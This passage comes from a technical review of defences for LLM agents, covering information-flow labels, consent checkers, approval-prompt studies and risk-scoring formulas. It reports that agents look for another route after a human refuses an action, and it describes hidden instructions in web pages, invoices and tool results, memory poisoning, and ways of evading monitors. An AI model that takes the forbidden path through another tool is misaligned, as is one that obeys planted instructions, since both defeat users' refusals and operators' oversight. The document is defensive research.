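An outsider can confuse the agent about a task's purpose, but the checker never receives that conversation. Shim and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. The first presents disclosure as ordinary shared work, the second extracts information from what the agent leaves unchanged, and the third splits the request and the disclosure between two channels. Against a prompt that made the agent follow a strict consent procedure, these attacks obtained 52%, 76% and 44% of the sensitive items. Against FlowSeal, they obtained 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. Across all the attacks in the study, FlowSeal's leakage ranged from 0 to 3.3%.

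The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five prompt-based defences. The next table shows the results of removing one part at a time. The leakage figures are for the shared-work attack.

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Agent gets no guidance on the privacy rules | 8.8% | 74.4% |
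| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |

Without a working checker, the system either leaks a quarter of the items or is useless. The data owners in this test ignored every request for consent, so blocked items could not be released later. The last row suggests that differences of about one point mean little, because a checker that refused everything still had a higher measured leak rate than the working checker.

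In the second row, leakage rose from 0.5% to 8.8% when Shim and colleagues removed the guidance to the agent. This result is harder to reconcile with the design, because they say the guidance is not critical for security, since the interceptor works without it. Leakage probably rose because a checker with a fixed miss rate lets more through when more bad drafts reach it.

The harmless tasks needed no private data, so they did not test whether FlowSeal allows proper sharing. In a separate test, the data owner was told to agree to any request, so sharing was the correct result. FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of the items, while the four other defences shared between 61% and 86%. Its agent asked for consent less often. A company that adopted such a system would have few leaks, but many employees would have to wait for information they were entitled to.

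According to Shim and colleagues, the checker's main weakness is paraphrase. An attacker might also spread one fact over several messages that each look harmless. The checker is not fully isolated either, because the agent writes the proposed output, and an outsider who can influence the agent can therefore influence half of what the checker reads. The study left out prompt injection, which is how an outsider would try this. The checker does not read output sent to approved recipients, so it would not have stopped the file of invoice rows.

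A verdict of SAFE lowers the chance that private data is present, not the harm if it is. Suppose 5% of drafts contain private data, and a checker misses 5% of those and wrongly blocks 10% of the others. The chance that a draft marked SAFE contains private data is

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.003.

If a leak would cost £50,000, the expected loss falls from £2,500 to about £150 per draft. That loss may be acceptable for one email but not for a thousand.

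### A mistaken criticism of FIDES

Shim and colleagues also claim that the language model alone enforces the policy in FIDES, which would make it vulnerable to the same confusion. But in the algorithm Costa and colleagues published, ordinary code performs the policy check, and persuading the model does not change the labels.

Someone could still work out which entries on a shared page are genuine from the pattern of deletions, because the FIDES guarantee doesn't cover what can be inferred from an agent's choice of steps. Whether FIDES would stop this depends on whether the operator treats a deletion as sending data. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, partly because they could not fit it into their benchmark, so their results do not show which system protects better.

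### Asking people less often

A person knows what they meant, which no check can work out, but every question takes their attention. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of questions without relaxing the policy. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES. It can see the labels and each tool's policy, so it can plan around them, and it has to justify opening any hidden data before it does so.

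Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. Suppose a harmless email contains ten tasks that each need a restricted tool. The user would have to approve ten actions if the agent read the email as untrusted text, but endorsing the email first covers all ten. Kolluri and colleagues did not offer declassification in the same way, because whether private data may be disclosed depends on the situation, so Prudentia asks about each disclosure.

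They measure the result in two ways. If v is the number of tool calls in a run that break the policy and so need a person's approval, then

human load = sum of v over all completed tasks,

TCR@k = share of all tasks completed with v ≤ k.

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anyone. The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from 2025.

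| Agent | Completed without asking | Human load |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when labels break the policy | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

The last figure is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction. Most of the reduction with this model came from labels and hidden data, and planning around the policy added little. Planning mattered much more with o4-mini, where it cut the human load from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed (with any number of approvals) fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%.

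No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would grant them and would refuse anything caused by an injection. Endorsement relies more heavily on that assumption, because a user who endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction clears that instruction for every later step.

Users may also find it unnatural to be asked whether they trust a piece of data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was running, and none let users put trust labels on data. Wang and colleagues doubt that effort explains the lack of labels, since the research designs that need the least labelling have not been adopted either. They suggest that people readily judge whether an action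 is risky but do not think of data as carrying trust. If so, users will answer "may I send this payment?" better than "do you trust this email?", even though the second question saves time.

### How much an approval is worth

The best evidence on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe. But the difference suggests that users read plans more closely than permission prompts.

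Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that Anthropic now uses in place of most prompts blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who saw more than 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

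*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found that the classifier's miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks was far higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real traffic, partly because the classifier did not monitor changes to files. The comparison with human reviewers used obvious dangers, so its results may not hold when the danger depends on what the user meant.

Other studies find that people approve actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 (40%) that went beyond the task. Participants who had written their own permission rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached a prompt, but those were a different selection of actions, so the rules may not have caused the difference. *Don't Let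 AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

Better approval prompts help reviewers. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four screens. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the chance that an approved request is unsafe if 5% of all requests are unsafe.

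| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time | Risk after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 3.1% |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 2.5% |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.9% |
| Same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.5% |

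The fourth screen would show the reviewer that report.csv was built from raw invoice rows. The system needs the file's lineage to show this, so carrying origins with the data helps people as well as automatic checks. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The improvement from log to summary might be chance, since it is estimated at 7.9 points with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of these two screens.

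These results are probably optimistic for real work. The volunteers made only 12 decisions, so they had little time to tire, and attacks were common enough to keep them alert. The summaries they saw were also correct, but the automatic monitor that would write them detected 89% of violations in a separate test.

Even on the best screen, an approval only cuts the risk from 5% to 1.5%. By the same calculation, approval from Anthropic's testers would leave it above 4%, assuming they approve nearly every safe command. Setting distrust to zero whenever somebody clicks "allow" therefore greatly understates the remaining risk. The approval should cover only the exact action shown on the screen, so that the agent cannot change the recipient or the file afterwards.

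A run of past approvals should not lower the weight of the next request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. A refusal should therefore raise the weight of other actions with the same effect, or the agent may reach the forbidden result through another tool without asking for approval.

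### Whether weights should fall with age

Age alone is a poor reason to lower a weight, because a hidden instruction works just as well in a four-month-old file as in a new one, and an attacker loses nothing by waiting. Halving weights every 30 days would cut the distrust of a vendor's page from 0.05 to about 0.003 after four months, even if nobody had checked the page in that time. A new scan with an improved detector, or news that the site had been attacked, would be a better reason to change the weight.

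Data sometimes becomes less sensitive over time, but usually because of an event. A company's quarterly results are secret only until the company publishes them, so lowering their weight at a fixed rate would release them too early or restrict them for too long. An operator can instead attach a release date or condition to such data, and set neither for data like a medical diagnosis, which may stay sensitive for life.

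Trust should expire. If a trusted web page has a 1% chance each month of being taken over, the chance of a takeover within a year is about 11%, so an endorsement of the live page should lapse and need renewing. An endorsement of a saved copy can last longer, because the system can verify that the copy has not changed. Permissions also go out of date, since people grant them for one task and forget them. Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" buttons generally only widen what an agent may do, and that just two of the 21 products supported any narrowing. If approvals ended with the task, a mistaken approval would not carry over to later tasks.

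## Keeping weights attached across memory, sessions and systems

Suppose the assistant in the salary example ends its work by saving a note to a memory that all the company's agents share: "212 staff, so tier 4. The vendor needs a full staff list for an accurate quote." The second sentence comes from the hidden instruction on the vendor's page. A week later, a purchasing agent that has never opened the page or the spreadsheet reads the note and prepares the order. If the note has lost its label, it looks like advice from another of the company's agents, and the purchasing agent may attach the staff list.

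### Where labels get lost

Labels usually disappear when software turns data into something new, or hands it to a system that has nowhere to put a label.

| Place | How the label disappears |
|---|---|
| Summary | The model writes new text, and the software saves it without working out a label from the sources |
| Vector database, which finds passages by meaning | The loader splits a document into passages and copies the text, but not the document's label or list of readers |
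| Saved memory | The agent stores a sentence as a fact, with no record of who supplied it |
| File | The label belongs to the original, and an exported or copied version starts without one |
| Message between agents | The recipient treats the content as coming from the sending agent, not from the web page that agent had read |
| Tool that returns bare text | The tool reads labelled records but replies with a plain string |

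Losing a distrust weight is harder to notice than losing a sensitivity weight. A person or a detector may spot salaries in a note, but nothing in the wording of Monday's note shows that an outsider supplied half of it. A system that weights data by origin can make this worse by giving the note a low distrust weight because it came from the company's own memory. Text from a stranger's page then becomes trusted because an agent saved it and read it back.

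### What to store with the data

To prevent this, the system has to save a record along with the note.

| Field | Monday's note | Use a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A digital fingerprint of the text | Shows whether anyone has edited the note |
| Origin | The request, the spreadsheet and the vendor's page, with the version of each | Lets the system recalculate the weights and count each source once |
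| Label | Sensitivity 0.8, distrust 0.0595 | Gives the note its weights on retrieval |
| Time | When the agent saved the note, and which detector had scanned the page | Shows which checks and endorsements are out of date |
| Derivation | A model wrote it after reading all three sources | Shows that the text may contain anything from any of them |

The software that saves the note should write this record, because a hostile page could cause the model to write a false one. When the note is retrieved, the system restores its weights before the purchasing agent reads the text, then combines them with the weights already in the agent's context. The agent's draft then has a distrust of at least 0.0595, and a reviewer can trace the request for a staff list back to the vendor's page.

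The origins matter because weights change. Suppose the company learns on Thursday that somebody has taken over the vendor's site, and it raises the page's distrust from 0.05 to 0.9. If the system had stored only a number, the note would stay at 0.0595. With the origins, it can find every note that used the page and recalculate this one as

1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.9) = 0.901.

Files need the same treatment. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, propose a rule for labelling them. Files from a signed, trusted installation start as clean, while downloads and files from users or outside systems start as untrusted. Once a model has read untrusted content, the system marks every file it writes as derived from that content. Only a check outside the model can remove the mark. The mark has to last across sessions and belong to the file itself, not to its name or folder, so that renaming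 the file does not clear it. Copying is harder because it creates a new file, so the program that makes the copy has to carry the mark over.

This is the cautious propagation rule applied to storage, so it also leads to label creep.

### SPA: labels across successive requests

Girrens and Wang built SPA for cases like the one where an agent fetches an invoice with an attacker's account number on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. SPA stores each result's value, label and short description separately. On Tuesday, the planner receives only the description, such as "payment details from the Acme invoice". The planner wrote that description on Monday, before any tool had fetched the invoice, so an instruction hidden in the invoice cannot reach the planner through memory.

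The planner then writes a complete plan, and SPA checks it before running any step. A "retrieve" step brings back the stored value with its original label. The account number is still untrusted, so SPA rejects the plan if the operator has set the payment tool to require trusted inputs.

SPA also labels decisions. Suppose the plan is to pay a known supplier if the invoice says "urgent". The supplier, account and amount all come from the user, but whoever wrote the invoice decides whether the payment happens. SPA therefore calculates the label of each step as

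label(step) = label(conditions) ⊔ label(input₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(inputₙ),

where ⊔ keeps the stricter confidentiality and the lower trust. The condition makes this payment untrusted, and SPA rejects it too. A loop works the same way, because an untrusted list determines how many times the steps inside it run.

A variable that a program leaves unchanged can also reveal a secret, as in CaMeL's interpreter, so labelling conditions is not enough. SPA's planning language prevents this leak by letting a plan set each variable only once and discarding any variable set inside a condition when the condition ends.

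To test SPA, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on the results of earlier ones. They placed each injection at the start of a conversation and ran 949 attacks on each version. The agent used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No label checks, planner sees stored values | 65.9% | 0.6% |
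| No label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The last column amounts to about six, three and two attacks. In two runs with label checks, SPA had already rejected the plan when the benchmark recorded a success, so there may have been no real successes. Planning before reading stopped nearly every attack without the labels, and the label checks then cut completed tasks by almost half.

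This test shows the downsides of SPA's labels much better than their benefit. Attacks almost never worked even when the planner could read everything in memory, which suggests that the attacks were poor at exploiting memory. Girrens and Wang acknowledge this and leave for future work attacks in which a stored value, such as the account number, becomes dangerous in a later request.

The results are more informative about whether an agent can use a memory it cannot read. When an earlier request had stored the result a later one needed, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. These rates fall to 80.1% and 73.4% if cases where SPA had never stored the needed result also count as failures.

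Label checks ended about 45% of runs, typically because a plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted inputs. SPA does not give the planner a reason for the rejection or allow a retry, since repeated attempts could help an attacker find a plan that passes. It also has no way to mark a value as trusted after checking it, so a user with a genuine invoice cannot proceed.

### APPA: unlabelled tools and blocked steps

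*APPA* addresses two practical problems that SPA leaves open: how to handle unlabelled tools, and what an agent can do after a refusal. Each label specifies the permitted readers and a level of trust. If a tool has no label, APPA keeps a partial label for the agent's context rather than guessing the tool's label. The partial label contains the strictest label established so far and a list of sources that are still unknown.

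Suppose the purchasing agent reads Monday's note from an old memory store that kept no labels. The agent can still summarise the note or compare it with other quotes. When it tries to email the vendor, APPA has to determine who may read the data, so it runs a "cast", a function the operator has registered to label unknown data. Each cast has a ceiling, the most lenient label it may assign. If the ceiling for this store is "staff only, untrusted", the cast cannot clear the note for an outside vendor, even if the text manipulates it. If no cast applies, APPA blocks the email. This is safer than the rule in SEAgent that allowed an action when somebody had forgotten to label a database.

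The paper proves that a cast can never relax a label that APPA has already established. A cast can still assign a wrong label within its ceiling, so the protection depends on the ceilings and the quality of the casts.

APPA checks each call against the label the context would have after the call. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one test scenario, a tool opens a confidential legal packet and emails it to outside counsel. The agent has read nothing confidential before the call, so a check of its current label would allow the email. APPA adds the packet's declared label first and blocks the call. It also checks the tool's actual output before the model sees it, in case the declared label was wrong.

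Reading more data never relaxes a context label, so each refusal comes with a list of possible ways forward:

- **A missing step.** The agent completes something the policy requires first, such as logging legal clearance before it sends contract terms.
- **A ruling.** A person or an automatic rule approves this exact call. The approval does not change the label and cannot be used again.
- **A transformation.** Registered code replaces the data, for example with a redacted copy.
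- **A child branch.** A temporary copy of the agent reads the risky data in place of the original.

The child branch starts with its parent's context and label, because a child with a clean label could send out secrets that the parent had already read. In the salary example, a child could read the vendor's page and return only a number from 1 to 8. APPA would then discard everything else the child read and wrote. The vendor may still have influenced the number, so the number stays untrusted unless the operator has decided otherwise. Discarding the branch does not undo actions the child has already taken, such as sending an email.

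The paper tests this on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 workplace scenarios, with 200 runs for each of three models. With APPA, agents completed 88 to 90% of runs, and no attack succeeded. Without enforcement, they completed 90 to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30 to 39.5%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA's completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches, and to 35% without the suggested ways forward. Telling the agent what it can do next can therefore recover much of the useful work that strict labels block.

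These figures are probably higher than a company would see. The researchers designed the scenarios to exercise APPA's features, and the 600 runs repeat only 20 situations.

A separate benchmark, AgentThreatBench, includes tasks with poisoned memory. With an ordinary prompt, APPA completed 71 of 150 runs of these tasks, while a configuration of FIDES that did not check what passed from memory to the user completed all 150. When the prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in data, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against this FIDES configuration and none against APPA. Checking memory stopped the attacks, but more than half of the ordinary tasks failed.

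### OpenAgentFlow: one checkpoint for many agents

A company that buys agents from several suppliers may be unable to change how each agent stores its memory. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead puts one checkpoint between all the agents and the tools they use. In its example, an accounting agent reads the payroll, a finance agent uses the figures in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each step looks normal, and no agent has the whole history.

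OpenAgentFlow's checkpoint records sensitive values as they leave a protected source. If one agent looks up a phone number in the company's contacts and another later writes the same number into an email, the checkpoint recognises it and applies the rules for contact data. It does not rely on what agents report about where their data came from. If a label is lost, the checkpoint can attach a new one when it recognises the value. Like other text matching, this would catch a copied salary but not one reworded as "tier 4".

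Fixed rules and matching decide most cases. If an action is still unclear, a small language model can judge it, followed by a larger one if needed. The table compares OpenAgentFlow with AgentSpec, an existing rule-based monitor that the researchers adapted for the test. Each cell gives the share of forbidden actions blocked, then the share of permitted actions wrongly blocked.

| System | 300 general cases | 200 threat cases |
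|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, current action only | 0% / 0% | 17.0% / 0% |
| AgentSpec with the session's history | 94.2% / 8.6% | 94.8% / 23.4% |
| OpenAgentFlow | 95.3% / 7.8% | 96.1% / 6.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from access to the history, which helped AgentSpec nearly as much. OpenAgentFlow's more exact record of where values came from seems mainly to reduce false alarms in the threat cases, although only 47 of those cases were permitted actions.

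In the general cases, the rules and matching blocked every undisguised leak but missed all ten leaks with disguised values. Adding the language models caught one of those ten, and adding rule updates caught one more. The rules and matching also blocked all ten harmless values that looked sensitive, such as order numbers.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also report 19 correct decisions out of 20 in a test of forged and missing origins. In five of the cases, the value was disguised or written out in words and the expected answer was to allow the action, so the score partly measures whether the system behaves as its designers predicted, including where it fails. The forgery cases are better evidence, because they show that an agent's false claim about a source does not become part of the trusted record.

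On 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo, OpenAgentFlow caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly stopped 2% of safe ones. But each step was a separate session, and the test mostly exercised the rules and language models, so it provides little evidence of how well OpenAgentFlow tracks data between agents. In 98 runs on a simulated Android phone, which included control through the screen, OpenAgentFlow blocked 82.5% of attacks.

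OpenAgentFlow keeps its record of values for only one session. It could track the salaries from one agent to another on Monday, but it would not detect them in the note a week later. A company would need to save the record with the note, as SPA does, and use the checkpoint to catch values whose labels other software had dropped.

### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, already passes sensitivity labels on to new content. Microsoft says the content inherits the label of its source file, or the highest-priority label if there are several sources. Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) reports, citing July 2026 release notes, that this applies to files Copilot generates and that users receive a notice if it cannot apply a label. Microsoft's *Summary and resources* says that labels in Power BI,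 its reporting tool, stay attached when data is exported to Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

Taking the highest-priority label works when labels form a single ranking, but it loses information when two labels restrict different groups. Suppose a draft combines a payroll file with board minutes, and the label on the minutes has the higher priority. The draft gets that label, so a board member who is not allowed to see the payroll could read salaries in it. Intersecting the two lists of readers, as FIDES does, would prevent this.

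Microsoft also documents that labels on containers, such as a team in Teams or a SharePoint site, do not pass to the items inside. It says that if Copilot summarises channel messages from a team labelled "Confidential", the messages will not show that label in Copilot Chat. This design limit means that an operator cannot protect a conversation by labelling only the team it belongs to.

Labels also do not apply directly to prompts or responses, according to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, and programs treat output differently. Microsoft notes that users can replace an inherited label and sometimes remove it. A label on a finished file may therefore reflect its sources or a user's later choice, which is another reason to store the derivation separately.

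These labels cover only sensitivity. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes newer work that also covers trust. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP lets a tool include a metadata field with its results, and Microsoft puts the labels there. A label can cover a whole result or an individual field. Software that does not support the labels can ignore them.

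| Component | What Microsoft describes |
|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Optional labels on results from code repositories |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent | Experimental label tracking, with policies for selected GitHub tools only |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents | A security module that hides untrusted data and checks tool calls |
| Open-source gateway | Adds labels and policies to tools that lack them, after somebody has configured each tool |

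GitHub's server labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. This stops a known attack in which a stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one to be posted as a comment. But labels based only on location don't record how the data got there. If an agent saved the vendor's hidden instruction in a private repository, the server would later return it as trusted.

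MCP also has simpler annotations, which indicate whether a tool only reads data, reaches the outside world or may destroy something. A client can cautiously infer labels from them, for example by treating everything from a tool that reaches the outside world as untrusted. According to Microsoft, the protocol did not yet include labels for trust and confidentiality, and the company planned to work with the MCP community on a proposal. Until the protocol includes such labels, developers who want two systems to exchange them have to agree on a format themselves.

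### Labels from another organisation

A label in a common format can still be false. Anyone who can write a message from the vendor's agent can also mark it "trusted". MCP's annotations have the same weakness because each server describes its own tools, so a client has to decide which servers to trust before it relies on their labels.

A digital signature can prove which organisation issued a label. It has to cover the content and the label together, or an attacker could move a genuine "trusted" label from one message to another. It should also cover the date and the intended recipient, so that nobody can reuse an old message elsewhere. The label can still be wrong, because a partner's agent could read a hostile page and sign a summary of it as trusted in good faith.

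The two organisations also need a shared scale. In the salary example, a sensitivity of 1 means the worst disclosure the company plans for, which might cost a small vendor £50,000 and a bank £50 million. A score of 0.8 from one is of little use to the other unless both tie their scores to money or to the same reference files. Lists of readers can also be hard to share, since the example label in Microsoft's account names its readers by internal identification codes, which another company could not match to people.

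Distrust is easier to compare because the recipient can count. If a partner sends 1,000 messages with a distrust of 0.01, about ten should be hostile. If the recipient finds 40, it should read that partner's 0.01 as 0.04. Until it has enough messages to check, it can use

distrust = max(own estimate for the sender, sender's claim),

so that an outside label can raise a weight but never lower it. The recipient can treat confidentiality in the same way, by adding the sender's restrictions to its own. APPA's ceilings offer a way to relax this later, since an operator could set the most lenient label it will accept from each partner and raise that limit as the partner's labels prove accurate.

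## Scoring an action and deciding whether it may proceed

When the assistant in the salary example drafts an email to the vendor, the draft inherits a sensitivity of 0.8 and a distrust of 0.0595, the chance that at least one of its inputs is hostile. These weights describe the data, but whether the email may be sent also depends on the harm sending it could do. The same draft does little harm if it is saved in the employee's own folder.

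### What the action adds

Four properties of an action affect how much harm it can do, whatever data it uses.

| Property | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Paying £20 | Paying £20,000 |
| Reversibility | Saving a draft that the employee can delete | Sending an email that nobody can recall |
| Reach | Changing one customer's record | Changing a template that 3,000 staff use |
| Destination | Sending salaries to the payroll provider, which already has them | Sending salaries to a software vendor |

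Shi and colleagues score an action by the highest of three similar grades:

R = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope).

Their example of a maximally irreversible action is sending an email, so under this formula the message telling Dana that a colleague will be late is as risky as an email with the whole payroll attached. Reversibility makes more sense as an adjustment to impact. Suppose a wrong change to a price list costs 100 units if nobody notices and 5 units to repair if somebody does, and staff notice nine times in ten. The average cost is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 units.

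The data's distrust weight gives the probability that something goes wrong, and the action determines most of the loss if it does. The sensitivity weight adds to the loss when the data would go to somebody who should not have it. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives the expected loss, a measure that computer security adopted well before language models.

### Fuzzy Multi-Level Security

Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, wanted to loosen the military model, which either allows an access or forbids it. They worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, where rigid rules had led people to create informal exceptions that nobody tracked. Their model gives each request to read something a score:

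risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure.

The value comes from the existing classification, on the assumption that each level represents roughly ten times the damage of the one below. The probability combines P₁, the chance that the reader gives in to temptation, with P₂, the chance of a slip of the tongue:

P = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂.

This is the probability rule for two inputs. The older model is the special case in which P₁ and P₂ can only be 0 or 1. To calculate P₁, Cheng and colleagues first define a temptation index T for a reader with clearance s and a file at level o, then turn it into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

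T = a^(o−s) / (m − o),

P₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − c))).

Here *a* is the growth in value per level, *k* sets the steepness of the curve, and *c* is the temptation at which the probability of a leak is 50%. Temptation grows without limit as a file's level approaches *m*, the point beyond which they think machines should not decide. P₂ depends on how much the reader needs that category of information, because an organisation accepts more risk of a slip when the need is strong.

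The next table uses the parameters in their example (*a* = 10, *m* = 11, *k* = 1, *c* = 3) for a reader with clearance 5, and assumes that P₂ is zero.

| File level | Value | P₁ | Risk | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 4.8% | 480 | Allow |
| 5 | 100,000 | 5.6% | 5,600 | Allow |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 27% | 270,000 | Forbid |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | nearly 100% | 10,000,000 | Forbid |

The system allows access if the risk is below a soft boundary and refuses it if the risk is above a hard boundary. Between the two, it allows access with safeguards, such as closer logging, a sandboxed program or a charge against the reader's risk allowance. A security officer can move both boundaries. In the paper's example, a brokerage gives its traders wider access during a market shock, when missing information could cost more than a leak.

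Cheng and colleagues call the probabilities a guess, and argue that every access policy is a guess about the future. They require only that the probability rises with temptation. That is enough to rank readers of the same file, but multiplying the probability by the file's value requires a more accurate estimate. With their example parameters, P₁ never falls below 4.7%, however trustworthy the reader. Someone with the highest clearance, 10, who reads a level-9 file therefore creates a risk of about 50 million, while someone with the lowest clearance who reads a level-7 file creates a risk of only 10 million. Any boundary that permits the first access also permits the second, which the older model forbids.

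The approach can handle uncertain labels. If a file has a 90% chance of being level 4 and a 10% chance of being level 6, its expected value is 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 109,000, so the system should treat it roughly as level 5. *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) extended the model to labels that are uncertain or change over time.

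The formulas describe people, and System S, the IBM prototype that used them, applied the risk score only when a person asked to see a result. It kept programs under strict labels. An agent is a program, and it usually fails because of what it has read, not because it is tempted. A version of the formulas for agents would replace P₁ with the distrust inherited from the agent's inputs, and could keep strict labels inside the system, as System S did.

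### Adding up points

Several recent schemes avoid probabilities and give points for each risky feature. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, a draft standard for approving agents' actions, calculates

score = min(100, capability + resource + context + history + anomaly).

At the standard level of autonomy, the system approves actions that score 39 or lower, asks a person about those that score 40 to 69, and refuses those that score 70 or more. The table uses the paper's example values.

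| Request | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from a public resource | 35 + 0 = 35 | Approve |
| Payment from a sensitive resource | 35 + 15 = 50 | Ask |
| Payment from a restricted resource | 35 + 45 = 80 | Refuse |
| Reading a public record at night, from outside the company network, after a recent refusal and unusually many requests | 0 + 0 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 15 = 70 | Refuse |

The last row shows the problem with adding. Odd hours and an unfamiliar network make an attack more likely, but an attack that can only read a public record does no harm. Multiplying probability by harm would give a risk of zero, while adding raises the score for suspicious circumstances even when no harm is possible.

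The formula also does not account for whether an action stems from untrusted data. In a demonstration, Fernandez hid an instruction in the result of a weather tool, and a small DeepSeek model twice tried to send 9,999 to an attacker's account. The protocol refused both times with a score of 80. It then refused a genuine $50 transfer to the user's savings account with the same score, because the score does not depend on the amount or the recipient. The demonstration shows that the protocol can enforce a ban on restricted payments, but not that the score distinguishes an attack from ordinary work. Fernandez says that a real system would class the savings account as sensitive, which would refer the $50 transfer to a person for review, but somebody would still have to make sure that an attacker's account got a stricter class.

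A fixed formula gives the same score for the same inputs, so an auditor can reconstruct any decision. Fernandez also checked a formal model of the protocol against 11 safety rules and found no violations. This is evidence that the software follows its rules, but not that a payment should get 35 points. A predictable formula also helps an attacker who knows it. In another of Fernandez's experiments, such an attacker kept every request within policy, so the protocol refused none of them.

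KYA, the scheme that takes a maximum for data and a sum for capabilities, scores an agent's design before it acts. Quadri starts every agent at 5 points, then adds 4 for each tool that can write, 8 for each tool that needs an administrator's permission and 30 if no human oversees the agent. Certain combinations multiply the total:

score = min(100, sum × min(2, m₁ × m₂ × …)).

For example, an agent that runs code and takes input from users gets a multiplier of 1.5, because an attacker who controls the input may control the code. In one of Quadri's scenarios, this raised the score from 63 to 94 and the category from "high" to "critical". Multipliers changed the category in two of six scenarios, but this doesn't show that the new categories are more accurate.

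A score for the whole agent helps decide which agents need a review before release, but it can't distinguish the payroll email from the message to Dana, because the same agent sends both.

### Dividing trust by risk

Shi and colleagues propose a ratio of trust to the action's risk, R. Trust is the product of five factors, each from 0 to 1: where the data came from, how certain the model is, whether its answers are consistent, where the tool came from and how safe the tool's output is. The action runs if the ratio is high, goes to the user if it is middling, and is blocked if it is low.

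For serious actions, the ratio barely changes with the differences that matter most. Suppose a payment has the maximum risk of 1. If trust falls from 0.99 to 0.90, so does the ratio. If those figures are probabilities that all is well, the chance of a loss has risen tenfold, from 1% to 10%. The product also depends on how many factors somebody decides to measure, since five factors of 0.9 give 0.59 and ten give 0.35.

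One of the survey's case studies shows another difficulty. An agent on a phone tried to buy tickets by tapping faster than a person could, and platforms such as WeChat and Alipay froze users' accounts. Shi and colleagues assign a low trust of 0.2 to this behaviour and calculate

1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2,

which is far below their threshold of 1.2. But if the agent had tapped at human speed and received a perfect 1 for behaviour, the ratio would have been 1.0, still below 1.2. With trust limited to 1, no action with a risk above 0.83 can ever reach that threshold. The low score for fast tapping did not decide the case.

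The next table compares the four schemes.

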